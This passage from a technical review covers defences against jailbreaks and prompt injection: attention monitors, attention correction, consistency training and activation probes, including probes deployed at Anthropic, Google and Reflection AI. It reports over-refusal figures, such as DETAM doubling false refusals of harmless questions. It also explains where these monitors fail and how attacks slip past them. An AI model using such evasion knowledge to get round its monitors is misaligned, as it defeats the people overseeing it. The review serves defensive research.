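Hung and colleagues reported accuracy as AUROC, the probability that the monitor rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The monitor scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on two sets of mostly short prompts, across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. On one of these sets, its score for Llama 3 was 0.986 with the selected heads but 0.821 with all of them, which supports the earlier point that broad averages can hide a few informative heads. *BASIS* (2026), which trains probes on attention, reports 1.000 for both its own method and Attention Tracker, so its benchmark is too easy to show which is better.

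Hung and colleagues did not report false-positive rates, which can be high even when the AUROC is high. If the scores of harmless and attacked inputs follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.97 that catches 95% of attacks also flags more than 15% of harmless inputs.

False-positive rates can also change sharply with the type of text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured them for other prompt-injection detectors on harmless outputs from AI agents' tools, and found rates from 0% to over 90%. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of tool outputs in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks such as banking and email. Those false alarms would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. Attention monitors need the same kind of test before anyone can rely on them in agents.

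### Why the monitor fails on long tool outputs

*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested Attention Tracker on AgentDojo. Its average AUROC over five models was 0.57, little better than guessing, and in Llama 3 the focus scores of harmless and attacked inputs largely overlapped. The test used only 51 samples, so the exact figure is uncertain. Attention Tracker averaged 0.72 and 0.89 on two other agent benchmarks.

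Dilution is one likely cause, because tool outputs are much longer than the prompts in the original tests. Suppose a selected head gives the instruction 0.8 of its attention when there are 100 data tokens, and the monitor raises an alarm when this score drops below 0.4. If each further data token draws as much attention relative to the instruction as each of the first 100, the score falls to 0.4 at 600 tokens, and any more will trigger the alarm even if all the text is harmless. Hung and colleagues found that longer data lowered the focus score only slightly, but they tested this on one model with a single instruction.

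Length is not the only problem. When Kawasaki and Lee examined Qwen2-1.5B on AgentDojo, 41.7% of its heads attended more to the instruction during attacks. Attention Tracker ignores such heads because it selects only those whose attention to the instruction falls. Kawasaki and Lee therefore developed AttnDA, which uses every head and gives each one a weight of roughly

$$w_h = \frac{\mu_{\text{attack}} - \mu_{\text{normal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{normal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{attack}}} .$$

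The monitor multiplies each head's share of attention to the instruction by a weight $w_h$ and adds up the results. A high total indicates an attack. Heads whose attention rises during attacks get positive weights, and heads whose attention varies a lot count for less.

When Kawasaki and Lee trained AttnDA on the simple sentences that Hung and colleagues had used, its AUROC on AgentDojo was only 0.62. Training on other AgentDojo examples raised this to 0.94, while Attention Tracker reached only 0.62 with the same examples. Under the same normal-distribution assumption as before, a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 would still flag about 29% of harmless inputs when set to catch 95% of attacks.

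Attention therefore does contain a signal in these long prompts, but it differs from the signal in other data. The weights that AttnDA learned on AgentDojo had a cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.17 with those it learned on other data, so a monitor would need examples from the setting where it will run. The attention-based methods still transferred better than the classifier that Kawasaki and Lee trained on the last layer's internal states. When the training and test sets differed, AttnDA averaged 0.79, Attention Tracker 0.75 and the classifier 0.58.

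None of these tests included jailbreaks, where a monitor would first have to find the request inside the user's message. The corrections researchers have tried on jailbreaks handle this problem in different ways.

### Suppressing the suffix's influence

The defence by Ben-Tov and colleagues acts on the vectors that attention heads carry from tokens in the user's message to template tokens. It ranks all of these vectors by attention weight and shrinks the top 1% to a tenth of their size. Optimised suffixes receive unusually large attention weights, so many of the shrunken vectors should come from the suffix, even though the defence does not identify the attack text.

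They tested the defence on 1,500 prompts with GCG suffixes, about 60% of which worked on each undefended model.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Loss on AlpacaEval | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 2.2 points | 1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 1.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |

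AlpacaEval measures the quality of replies to ordinary instructions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The defence more than halved attack success on every model and slightly lowered scores on both benchmarks.

The defence shrinks the selected vectors and leaves the other weights unchanged, so the request contributes no more to the head's output than before. The result therefore does not confirm that suffixes work by diverting attention. If the suffix had only taken attention away from the request, the head would still write too little along the refusal direction. The recovery is easier to explain if the suffix's vectors also oppose refusal. The model's rescaling steps may also amplify what remains of the request's contribution once the larger vectors have shrunk.

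### Sharpening attention with a temperature

Hu and colleagues first looked at two existing defences that disturb the tokens of a prompt, SmoothLLM and Token Highlighter. Stronger disturbance made GCG attacks fail more often and restored some attention to the harmful request. This fits their account of attention slipping, but damaging an attack's text would weaken the attack even if that account were wrong.

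They then designed Attention Sharpening to act on attention directly. While the model writes its reply, the defence divides the attention scores of the prompt tokens by a temperature $T$ below 1. If $s_i$ is the usual score of prompt token $i$ and $A_i$ its usual weight, the new weight is

$$A'_i = \Big(\sum_{j} A_j\Big)\,\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j/T}},$$

where both sums run over the prompt. The factor in front keeps the prompt's total share of attention unchanged, so the defence only redistributes attention within the prompt. It follows from the formula that

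$$\frac{A'_i}{A'_j} = \left(\frac{A_i}{A_j}\right)^{1/T},$$

so a lower temperature widens whatever gaps already exist. The defence has no information about which tokens belong to the request.

Whether sharpening raises the request's share of attention therefore depends on how attention is spread over the attack text. Suppose one request token has a weight of 0.2 and 16 attack tokens have 0.05 each. At $T = 0.5$, the request's share rises from 0.2 to 0.5, because its token outweighs each attack token. If a single attack token has all 0.8 instead, the request's share falls to about 0.06. Sharpening should thus help against text that spreads attention thinly, including harmless filler, but could reduce the request's share further when an attack concentrates attention on a few tokens.

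Hu and colleagues accept that Attention Sharpening could work whether the model's attention settles on the harmful request or on the attack text. In the first case, the model may detect the harmful request and refuse. In the second, it may write something irrelevant to the request, which also counts as a failed attack. The defence's success therefore doesn't confirm that restoring attention to the request restores refusal. Counting the refusals and irrelevant replies among the failed attacks would help to separate the two explanations.

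The test set contained only previously successful attacks from four methods. Attention Sharpening cut the average attack success rate across four models from 1.00 to 0.51, ranging from 0.28 for Gemma2-9B to 0.75 for Mistral-7B. A judge preferred the models' ordinary answers to those of a reference model 83.15% of the time without the defence and 80.72% with it. Token Highlighter did slightly better on both measures, with an attack success rate of 0.48 and a preference rate of 82.91%, but it needs an extra gradient calculation for each prompt.

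### Pointing selected heads back at the request

*DETAM* (Li, Jiang and Wei, 2025) tries to identify the user's request and direct more attention to it. It first compares how much attention each head gives to the average request token and the average attack token, both when the model resisted an attack and when it did not. It selects the heads that gave much more attention to the request, relative to the attack, when the model resisted. When a new prompt arrives, a language model marks the words that express the user's core intention. DETAM then increases the selected heads' attention to those words, using a scaling factor of 5, and correspondingly reduces their attention to everything else. It does this only for the first few tokens of the reply, where refusals usually begin.

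If the factor multiplies the weights before they are made to sum to one again, a request with a share $p$ ends up with

$$p' = \frac{5p}{5p + (1-p)},$$

which turns a share of 0.2 into 0.56.

Across five kinds of attack, DETAM cut the average success rate from 46.0% to 1.2% on Llama-2-7B and from 81.8% to 4.0% on Vicuna-13B, when every reply without a stock refusal phrase was counted as a success. When a language model judged the replies instead, the rate fell from 31.8% to 0.8% on Llama 2 and from 61.6% to 2.2% on Vicuna. The benefit was smaller on 200 jailbreaks based on real users' strategies, where the phrase-based rate fell from 18.5% to 10% on Llama 2 and from 76.5% to 26.5% on Vicuna.

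These results support the redirected-attention explanation more directly than those of Attention Sharpening, because DETAM deliberately returns attention to the request. But DETAM also takes attention from the attack text, so it would work both against a suffix that only diverts attention and against one that writes content opposing refusal. The choice of heads also matters less than the method's design implies. Against one suffix attack on Llama 3 8B, Li and colleagues reused the heads they had selected in Llama 2 and cut the attack's success rate from 96% to 4%. The same number of random heads cut it to 22%, so about four fifths of the reduction did not depend on choosing the right heads.

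Much of the defence's benefit may come from marking the request. Once another model has separated the harmful request from its wrapper, the defender could show the target model the request alone, which it would probably refuse. A fair comparison would test that simpler defence with the same marked words.

DETAM also made Llama 2 refuse more harmless questions on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. False refusals rose from 32.0% to 66.4%, compared with 77.6% and 78.0% under two competing defences. On ORBench-Hard, a harder set of the same kind, DETAM reduced false refusals from 92.3% to 85.7%. One plausible explanation for the XSTest increase is that DETAM gives the request more attention than it would get without an attack, which exaggerates the effect of alarming words.

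### Training attention to stay the same

Attention consistency training, which *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* introduces, changes the model in advance instead of correcting each run. For every training example, the original model processes the plain request and the model in training processes the same request in a wrapper. The method then compares the attention weights at tokens that both prompts contain. The loss averages the difference over layers $\ell$, heads $h$ and shared tokens $t$:

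$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{LHn}\sum_{\ell,h,t}\mathrm{JSD}\!\left(A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,\text{plain}}\,\Big\|\,A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,\text{wrapped}}\right),$$

with $L$ layers, $H$ heads in each layer and $n$ shared tokens. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It measures how far each of two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, lies from their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

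It is zero when the two distributions match and stays finite even when a token has zero weight in only one of them.

Gautam and colleagues trained each of five models for 500 steps on requests that the model refused in plain form but answered in at least one wrapper. They then measured attack success on 100 prompts from each of three sources.

| Model | ClearHarm | JailbreakBench | WildJailbreak |
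|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 51% → 23% | 42% → 11% | 32% → 21% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49% → 24% | 34% → 14% | 29% → 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% → 31% | 19% → 17% | 31% → 27% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6% → 27% | 2% → 22% | 5% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% → 30% | 20% → 18% | 17% → 25% |

The two Gemma models improved considerably. Llama's changes are small enough to be chance with 100 prompts per source. Qwen3-4B became much less safe on all three sources, by margins that are unlikely to be chance. It had refused nearly everything before training, so it had little room to improve. Only 65 of 400 candidate requests met the conditions for training, compared with 164 for Gemma-3-27B. Having so few requests might have made its training less reliable, but it doesn't explain why the model began to comply. The loss rewards stable attention and doesn't directly reward refusing.

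The improvement in Gemma is also uncertain evidence for redirected attention, because the training adjusts the matrices that determine what heads read out and write, as well as those that produce queries and keys. It can therefore keep later attention stable by changing the content that earlier heads write. A comparison with another method gives some support to targeting attention. Average attack success on ClearHarm was 35% before training, 27% after training for attention consistency, and 37% after training the models to keep their MLP activations stable, which could adjust the same matrices.

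The causal mask limits what attention consistency training can learn. A forced opening comes after the whole prompt and cannot change attention within it, so the loss is zero from the start. The training left the effect of forced openings unchanged in Gemma-3-27B and reduced it only from 52 to 46 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B. A suffix also cannot change where the request's tokens attend, so the loss could respond to a suffix attack only at tokens after the suffix, such as the template tokens.

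### Attacks and settings that attention defences miss

An attention monitor would not detect an attack that changes what the request's tokens contain but leaves attention unchanged, like the rewriting attack in the earlier example. Correcting attention would not help either, because the heads would attend more strongly to the altered content. Monitors that measure attention from the last prompt token, such as Attention Tracker, also miss a forced opening, because the forced words come after that token.

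The opposite error is also possible, since Gautam and colleagues found as much redirection in wrapper attacks that the model refused as in those that succeeded. An alarm may therefore indicate only that a prompt contains a wrapper, and not that the model is about to comply. This is acceptable for recording attempted attacks but less useful for deciding which replies to block. Attackers who know what a defence measures can also search for prompts that don't change it, so results on existing attacks may overstate the protection.

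Reading attention weights also slows the model and takes more memory. Models usually run on optimised attention code that never stores the full table of weights, so *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) had to use slower standard code to run Attention Tracker. Kawasaki and Lee found that such code raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a prompt of 2,048 tokens, while a classifier on internal states needed 2.2 gigabytes. The table has an entry for every pair of tokens in every head, so doubling the prompt's length quadruples the table's size.

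The monitor could in principle avoid most of this overhead, because it uses only the attention weights from the last token. In a model with 336 heads, that is fewer than 700,000 numbers for a 2,048-token prompt, compared with about 1.4 billion in the full table. Kawasaki and Lee suggest computing only those weights but did not implement this. Some newer models pose a more basic problem. In the hybrid Qwen model that *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* tested, only every fourth layer uses full attention, so the monitor cannot measure how the other layers move information between tokens.

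## Defences that read or correct representations

A defence that reads the residual stream might catch attacks that an attention monitor misses, as long as some trace of the harm remains there. The simplest such defence is a linear probe, which turns an internal state $x$ into a probability of harm:

$$p = \sigma(w^{\top}x + b).$$

The vector $w$ is a direction in the residual stream, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

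### From labelled examples to an alarm

To build a probe, developers run the model on examples labelled harmful or harmless and save its internal state at a chosen layer and token. They then adjust $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for the harmful examples and low for the harmless ones, without changing the model. Finally, they choose a threshold by running the probe on ordinary traffic. For example, to flag 0.1% of 10,000 harmless conversations, they would set the threshold just below the tenth-highest score.

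Even at such a strict threshold, most alarms will be false if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 in every million conversations are harmful and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags about 1,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one alarm in ten is correct. It is therefore safer to use a probe to select conversations for closer inspection than to use it to block them outright.

A probe at the last instruction token mostly detects harm, while one at the last template token mostly detects the model's decision to refuse. These two signals are easier to tell apart in some layers than in others. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, avoided choosing a layer by joining the states from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, this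 probe missed about 1.4% of the harmful replies, and probes that used fewer layers missed more.

A probe can also score every token of the conversation, including the reply as the model writes it. This makes training harder, because a label usually covers a whole conversation, and the harm may appear only near the end. If two conversations share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for the opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem by weighting each token's error by

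$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score before $\sigma$, averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and $\tau$ was 1. A token with a score of −3 gets only about 0.25% of the weight of a token with a score of 3, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless at almost no cost. The averaging also prevents a single odd token from raising an alarm.

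Another solution is to label smaller pieces of the conversation. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) used a language model to divide conversations into separate requests, actions and explanations, and to label each one. They compared probes trained on these labels with probes trained on one label per conversation, using an accuracy score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one matched pair, the detailed labels raised the score for finding harmful requests from 0.64 to 0.90, but slightly lowered the score for recognising that a conversation contained any harm, from 0.958 to 0.947.

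### A detector without a trained classifier

Yin and colleagues built a detector from the activity that remains along the refusal direction during an attack. They measure how much each component writes along that direction at the end of the prompt, then standardise the result using the component's mean and standard deviation on harmless prompts. A component becomes a candidate if its scores on harmful and harmless prompts overlap by less than 0.3. For a new prompt, the detector averages the $m$ highest standardised scores $z_c$ among the candidates:

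$$Z = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{top } m} z_c .$$

The detector flags the prompt if $Z$ exceeds a threshold. The researchers call the method training-free because it fits no classifier, but they still need labelled prompts to choose the components and the threshold. The detector isn't limited to a few robust heads. On Llama-3-8B it averages 875 of 1,055 candidates. The model has only 1,024 attention heads, so the candidates must include other components too. On Gemma-2-27B it averages only 38 of 952.

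The tests covered ten datasets, seven with ordinarily phrased requests and three with jailbreaks. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts. WildGuard is a separate language model trained to detect harmful text.

| Test set | Llama 3's own refusals | Detector on Llama 3 | WildGuard | Llama 2's own refusals | Detector on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
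| HarmBench with attacks | 0.864 | 0.891 | 0.922 | 0.832 | 0.797 |
| SALAD-Bench | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.970 | 0.581 | 0.649 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.888 | 0.943 | 0.978 | 0.885 | 0.880 |
| ToxicChat | 0.584 | 0.804 | 0.707 | 0.543 | 0.788 |
| Average of all ten, weighted by size | 0.797 | 0.888 | 0.880 | 0.664 | 0.752 |

On Llama 3, the detector scored 0.008 higher than WildGuard overall, but WildGuard did better on all three jailbreak sets (the first three rows). The detector's overall lead comes from ToxicChat, a large collection of real user conversations. On Llama 2, the detector did slightly worse than the model's own refusals on two of the jailbreak sets. It did much better than refusals on some models that refuse less reliably. On SALAD-Bench, for example, Gemma-2B's refusals scored 0.270 and the detector scored 0.976.

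On a set of harmless requests that models often refuse, the detector on Llama 3 wrongly flagged 58%. This was better than Llama 3 itself, which refused 67%, but a service that blocked every flagged prompt would still reject most of these requests.

### Recognising the style of a jailbreak

In a study from February 2026, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, trained classifiers to distinguish jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones. For each layer, they stacked the internal states of many prompts into a three-way table, with one axis for prompts, one for token positions and one for the entries of each vector. They then approximated this table as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

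$$X_{ntk} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_{nr}\,b_{tr}\,c_{kr}.$$

The 20 numbers $a_{n1},\dots,a_{n20}$ summarise prompt $n$, and a small classifier uses them to decide whether it is a jailbreak.

Kadali and Papalexakis tested eight models, including base models, a state-space model and an abliterated Llama. The classifiers had high F1 scores on all of them, often from the early layers onwards. This is useful for detection, but it is weak evidence about how jailbreaks defeat refusal, because the classifiers also worked on base models, which have no safety training to defeat. They probably recognise the style of the prompts, most of which used personas, role-play or instructions to ignore rules. The data contained no optimised suffixes, and the labels recorded whether a prompt was a jailbreak attempt, not whether it worked.

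Kadali and Papalexakis also averaged attention maps over all heads and all prompts of each kind. The jailbreak and ordinary maps differed in only a few places, which they interpret as targeted rerouting of attention. However, the two sets of prompts contained different text, which would change attention even without any effect on refusal. Hu and colleagues compared the same request with and without attack text, which is better evidence of redirection.

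### Probes in deployed systems

According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed systems that screen conversations with a probe before using a more expensive classifier. In Anthropic's system, a linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal states throughout each conversation. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the text, and the system combines the two scores:

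$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}} .$$

The probe takes little compute because it reads states the model has already computed. For a model with 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In other experiments, Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

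In a month-long trial, the probe passed about 5.5% of real traffic to the classifier. The table compares this system with two that use only text classifiers. Cost is relative to the previous generation. A serious jailbreak is one that gets detailed answers to at least six of eight target questions about weapons.

| System | Relative cost | Refusal rate on real traffic | Serious jailbreaks found by testers |
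|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The system with the probe clearly uses less compute than the two text classifiers, but it is unclear whether it is more robust. At the classifiers' failure rate, we would expect 1.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one with the probe could easily be luck. The testers spent about 1,700 hours on the system with the probe, and none found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions.

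According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Google DeepMind, 2026), Google has added probes to production versions of Gemini. Alfano and colleagues compare Google's design with others. Google's probe transforms each token's state with a small neural network, averages the results over sliding windows and takes the highest average. A probe from OpenAI also uses a small neural network and a weighted average. The weights in these averages belong to the probe, so neither design monitors the model's own attention.

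Reflection AI built its own probe to detect cyber misuse of its Beam model (Alfano et al.). The probe reads one layer and keeps a running memory of the conversation, so its score for each token also depends on earlier tokens. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful requests and actions in new conversations and flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations. When that limit was lowered to 1%, it caught only 65.0% of the harmful requests and actions. At the 5% setting, it flagged just 0.56% of 3,217 harmless sessions of ordinary programming.

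With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the model's output speed by 4.8% when it shared the model's processors and by 0.6% when it had its own processor. Sharing also lengthened the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

To test the probe on jailbreaks, Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. The success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when they counted only attacks that the probe had not flagged by the end of the successful reply. For 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, at least one attack still succeeded without being flagged. In 28% of harmful conversations in the main test, the first alarm came after the first harmful passage. A system that releases text or runs commands immediately could do damage before such an alarm.

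### Correcting the computation

A defence can also change the model's internal computation. Kadali and Papalexakis used their classifiers to find the layers that reacted most strongly to each prompt, and skipped those layers. On an abliterated Llama 3.1 8B, this stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted 6 of 100 ordinary replies. Skipping only the attention components stopped 61 and disrupted 8. Skipping attention removes both the redirected attention and the content it writes, and skipping a whole layer also removes its MLP, so the comparison does not show that written content matters more than redirected attention. Incoherent replies to jailbreaks counted as successes, so the defence may often work by breaking the reply rather than restoring refusal.

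Head Competition Steering, which Deng and colleagues developed, is more selective. It uses the safety heads and continuation heads they had identified. For every token of the reply, it runs the model normally, then with the safety heads' output multiplied by three, and then with the continuation heads' output multiplied by three. Each run gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and the defence combines the three sets:

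$$z_{\text{HCS}} = z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{safety}} - z_{\text{cont}}).$$

Suppose the normal run scores "Sorry" at 2.0 and "First" at 4.0, so the model would comply. Amplifying the safety heads gives 2.5 and 3.8, while amplifying the continuation heads gives 1.8 and 4.3. With $\alpha = 3$, "Sorry" rises to $2.0 + 3 \times 0.7 = 4.1$ and "First" falls to $4.0 - 3 \times 0.5 = 2.5$, so the model starts to refuse.

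The table shows attack success rates for forced openings, along with scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

| Defence | Llama 2: JailbreakBench | Llama 2: MaliciousInstruct | Llama 2: IFEval | Qwen2.5: JailbreakBench | Qwen2.5: MaliciousInstruct | Qwen2.5: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 58% | 31.6 | 36% | 68% | 72.5 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 8% | 10% | 26.3 | 18% | 11% | 59.2 |
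| Steering with random heads | 24% | 53% | 28.8 | 30% | 67% | 65.1 |
| Head Competition Steering | 11% | 10% | 29.8 | 9% | 7% | 61.6 |
| Distilled version | 9% | 12% | 31.4 | 8% | 5% | 71.9 |

Steering with random heads barely reduced attack success, so the choice of heads matters. But on Qwen, the method cut the IFEval score by 10.9 points. Random heads cut it by 7.4 points, so much of the loss seems to come from the way the method combines altered runs.

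Running the model three times per token also roughly triples the computation needed to write a reply. To avoid this, Deng and colleagues trained a copy of each model to imitate the steered model's next-token probabilities. The distilled copy needs only one run per token and kept nearly all of the original IFEval score. But it may have learned to produce similar replies in a different way, so its success is not further evidence for competition between heads.

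The results may be somewhat optimistic, because Deng and colleagues compared values of $\alpha$ on the same two sets of harmful requests that they used for the final results. They also tested only forced openings and did not measure how often the defence refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### When probes fail

A probe that reads the refusal signal may fail when an attack works. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal reaches 1.0, and a probe raises an alarm at the same level. Every successful attack must keep the signal below 1.0, so the probe catches none of them. With an alarm at 0.6, the probe catches attacks that leave the signal between 0.6 and 1.0, but it also flags harmless prompts in that range and still misses attacks that push the signal below 0.6.

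A harm probe avoids this problem only if the model still represents the harm, and some attacks suppress that signal in the prompt. A probe that also reads the reply may still detect the harm, since the signal can become stronger as the model writes its answer.

Scoring every token also helps against suffix attacks. A suffix can't change the states at the request's tokens, so it can't prevent an alarm that scoring those tokens would trigger. A probe that scores only the end of the prompt lacks this advantage.

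Both harm probes and refusal probes can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe mainly on long sessions in which the model used tools. On single harmful requests from another benchmark, it caught 78.7% at the same threshold, and the text classifiers outperformed it when few false alarms were acceptable. The probe's false alarm rate also varied with the source of the data. It flagged 2.5% of harmless synthetic conversations, 6.9% of harmless conversations from real use, and 19.3% of harmless conversations from one outside supplier, though the estimate for the supplier is imprecise. As with attention monitors, attackers may find prompts that keep a probe's scores low.

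### Combining attention with a probe

In principle, attention weights add no information to the residual stream, because a monitor with access to every residual stream vector could calculate them. But an attention score multiplies entries of vectors at two positions, and a linear probe can only add up weighted entries. Attention weights could therefore give a linear probe information that it can't compute.

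This information would help most against the diverting attack. A strong harm signal at the request, together with low attention to it, would suggest that the model has represented the harm but isn't using it. Long harmless text would lower attention without producing the harm signal, so requiring both could also avoid some false alarms. Measuring attention would not help against the rewriting attack, which leaves attention unchanged.

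Two detectors work best together when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. Detectors that read attention may also make different mistakes from those that read representations. In Kawasaki and Lee's tests on prompt injection, attention monitors transferred to new data better than a classifier that read internal states.

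Kadali and Papalexakis come closest to a direct comparison on jailbreaks. They found that attention outputs and full layer outputs both distinguish jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones, but they tested the two separately. Attention outputs also mix attention weights with written content, so the comparison can't show what the weights would add.

A combined monitor also has to catch enough extra attacks to justify its extra false alarms. Suppose an attention monitor and a probe each catch 80% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless prompts. If their mistakes are independent, flagging every prompt that either one flags catches 96% of attacks and flags about 2% of harmless prompts. If they miss the same attacks, the combination still catches only 80%. The combination should be compared with the probe alone at a threshold that also flags 2% of harmless prompts, since lowering the probe's threshold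 might catch just as many attacks without having to read attention.
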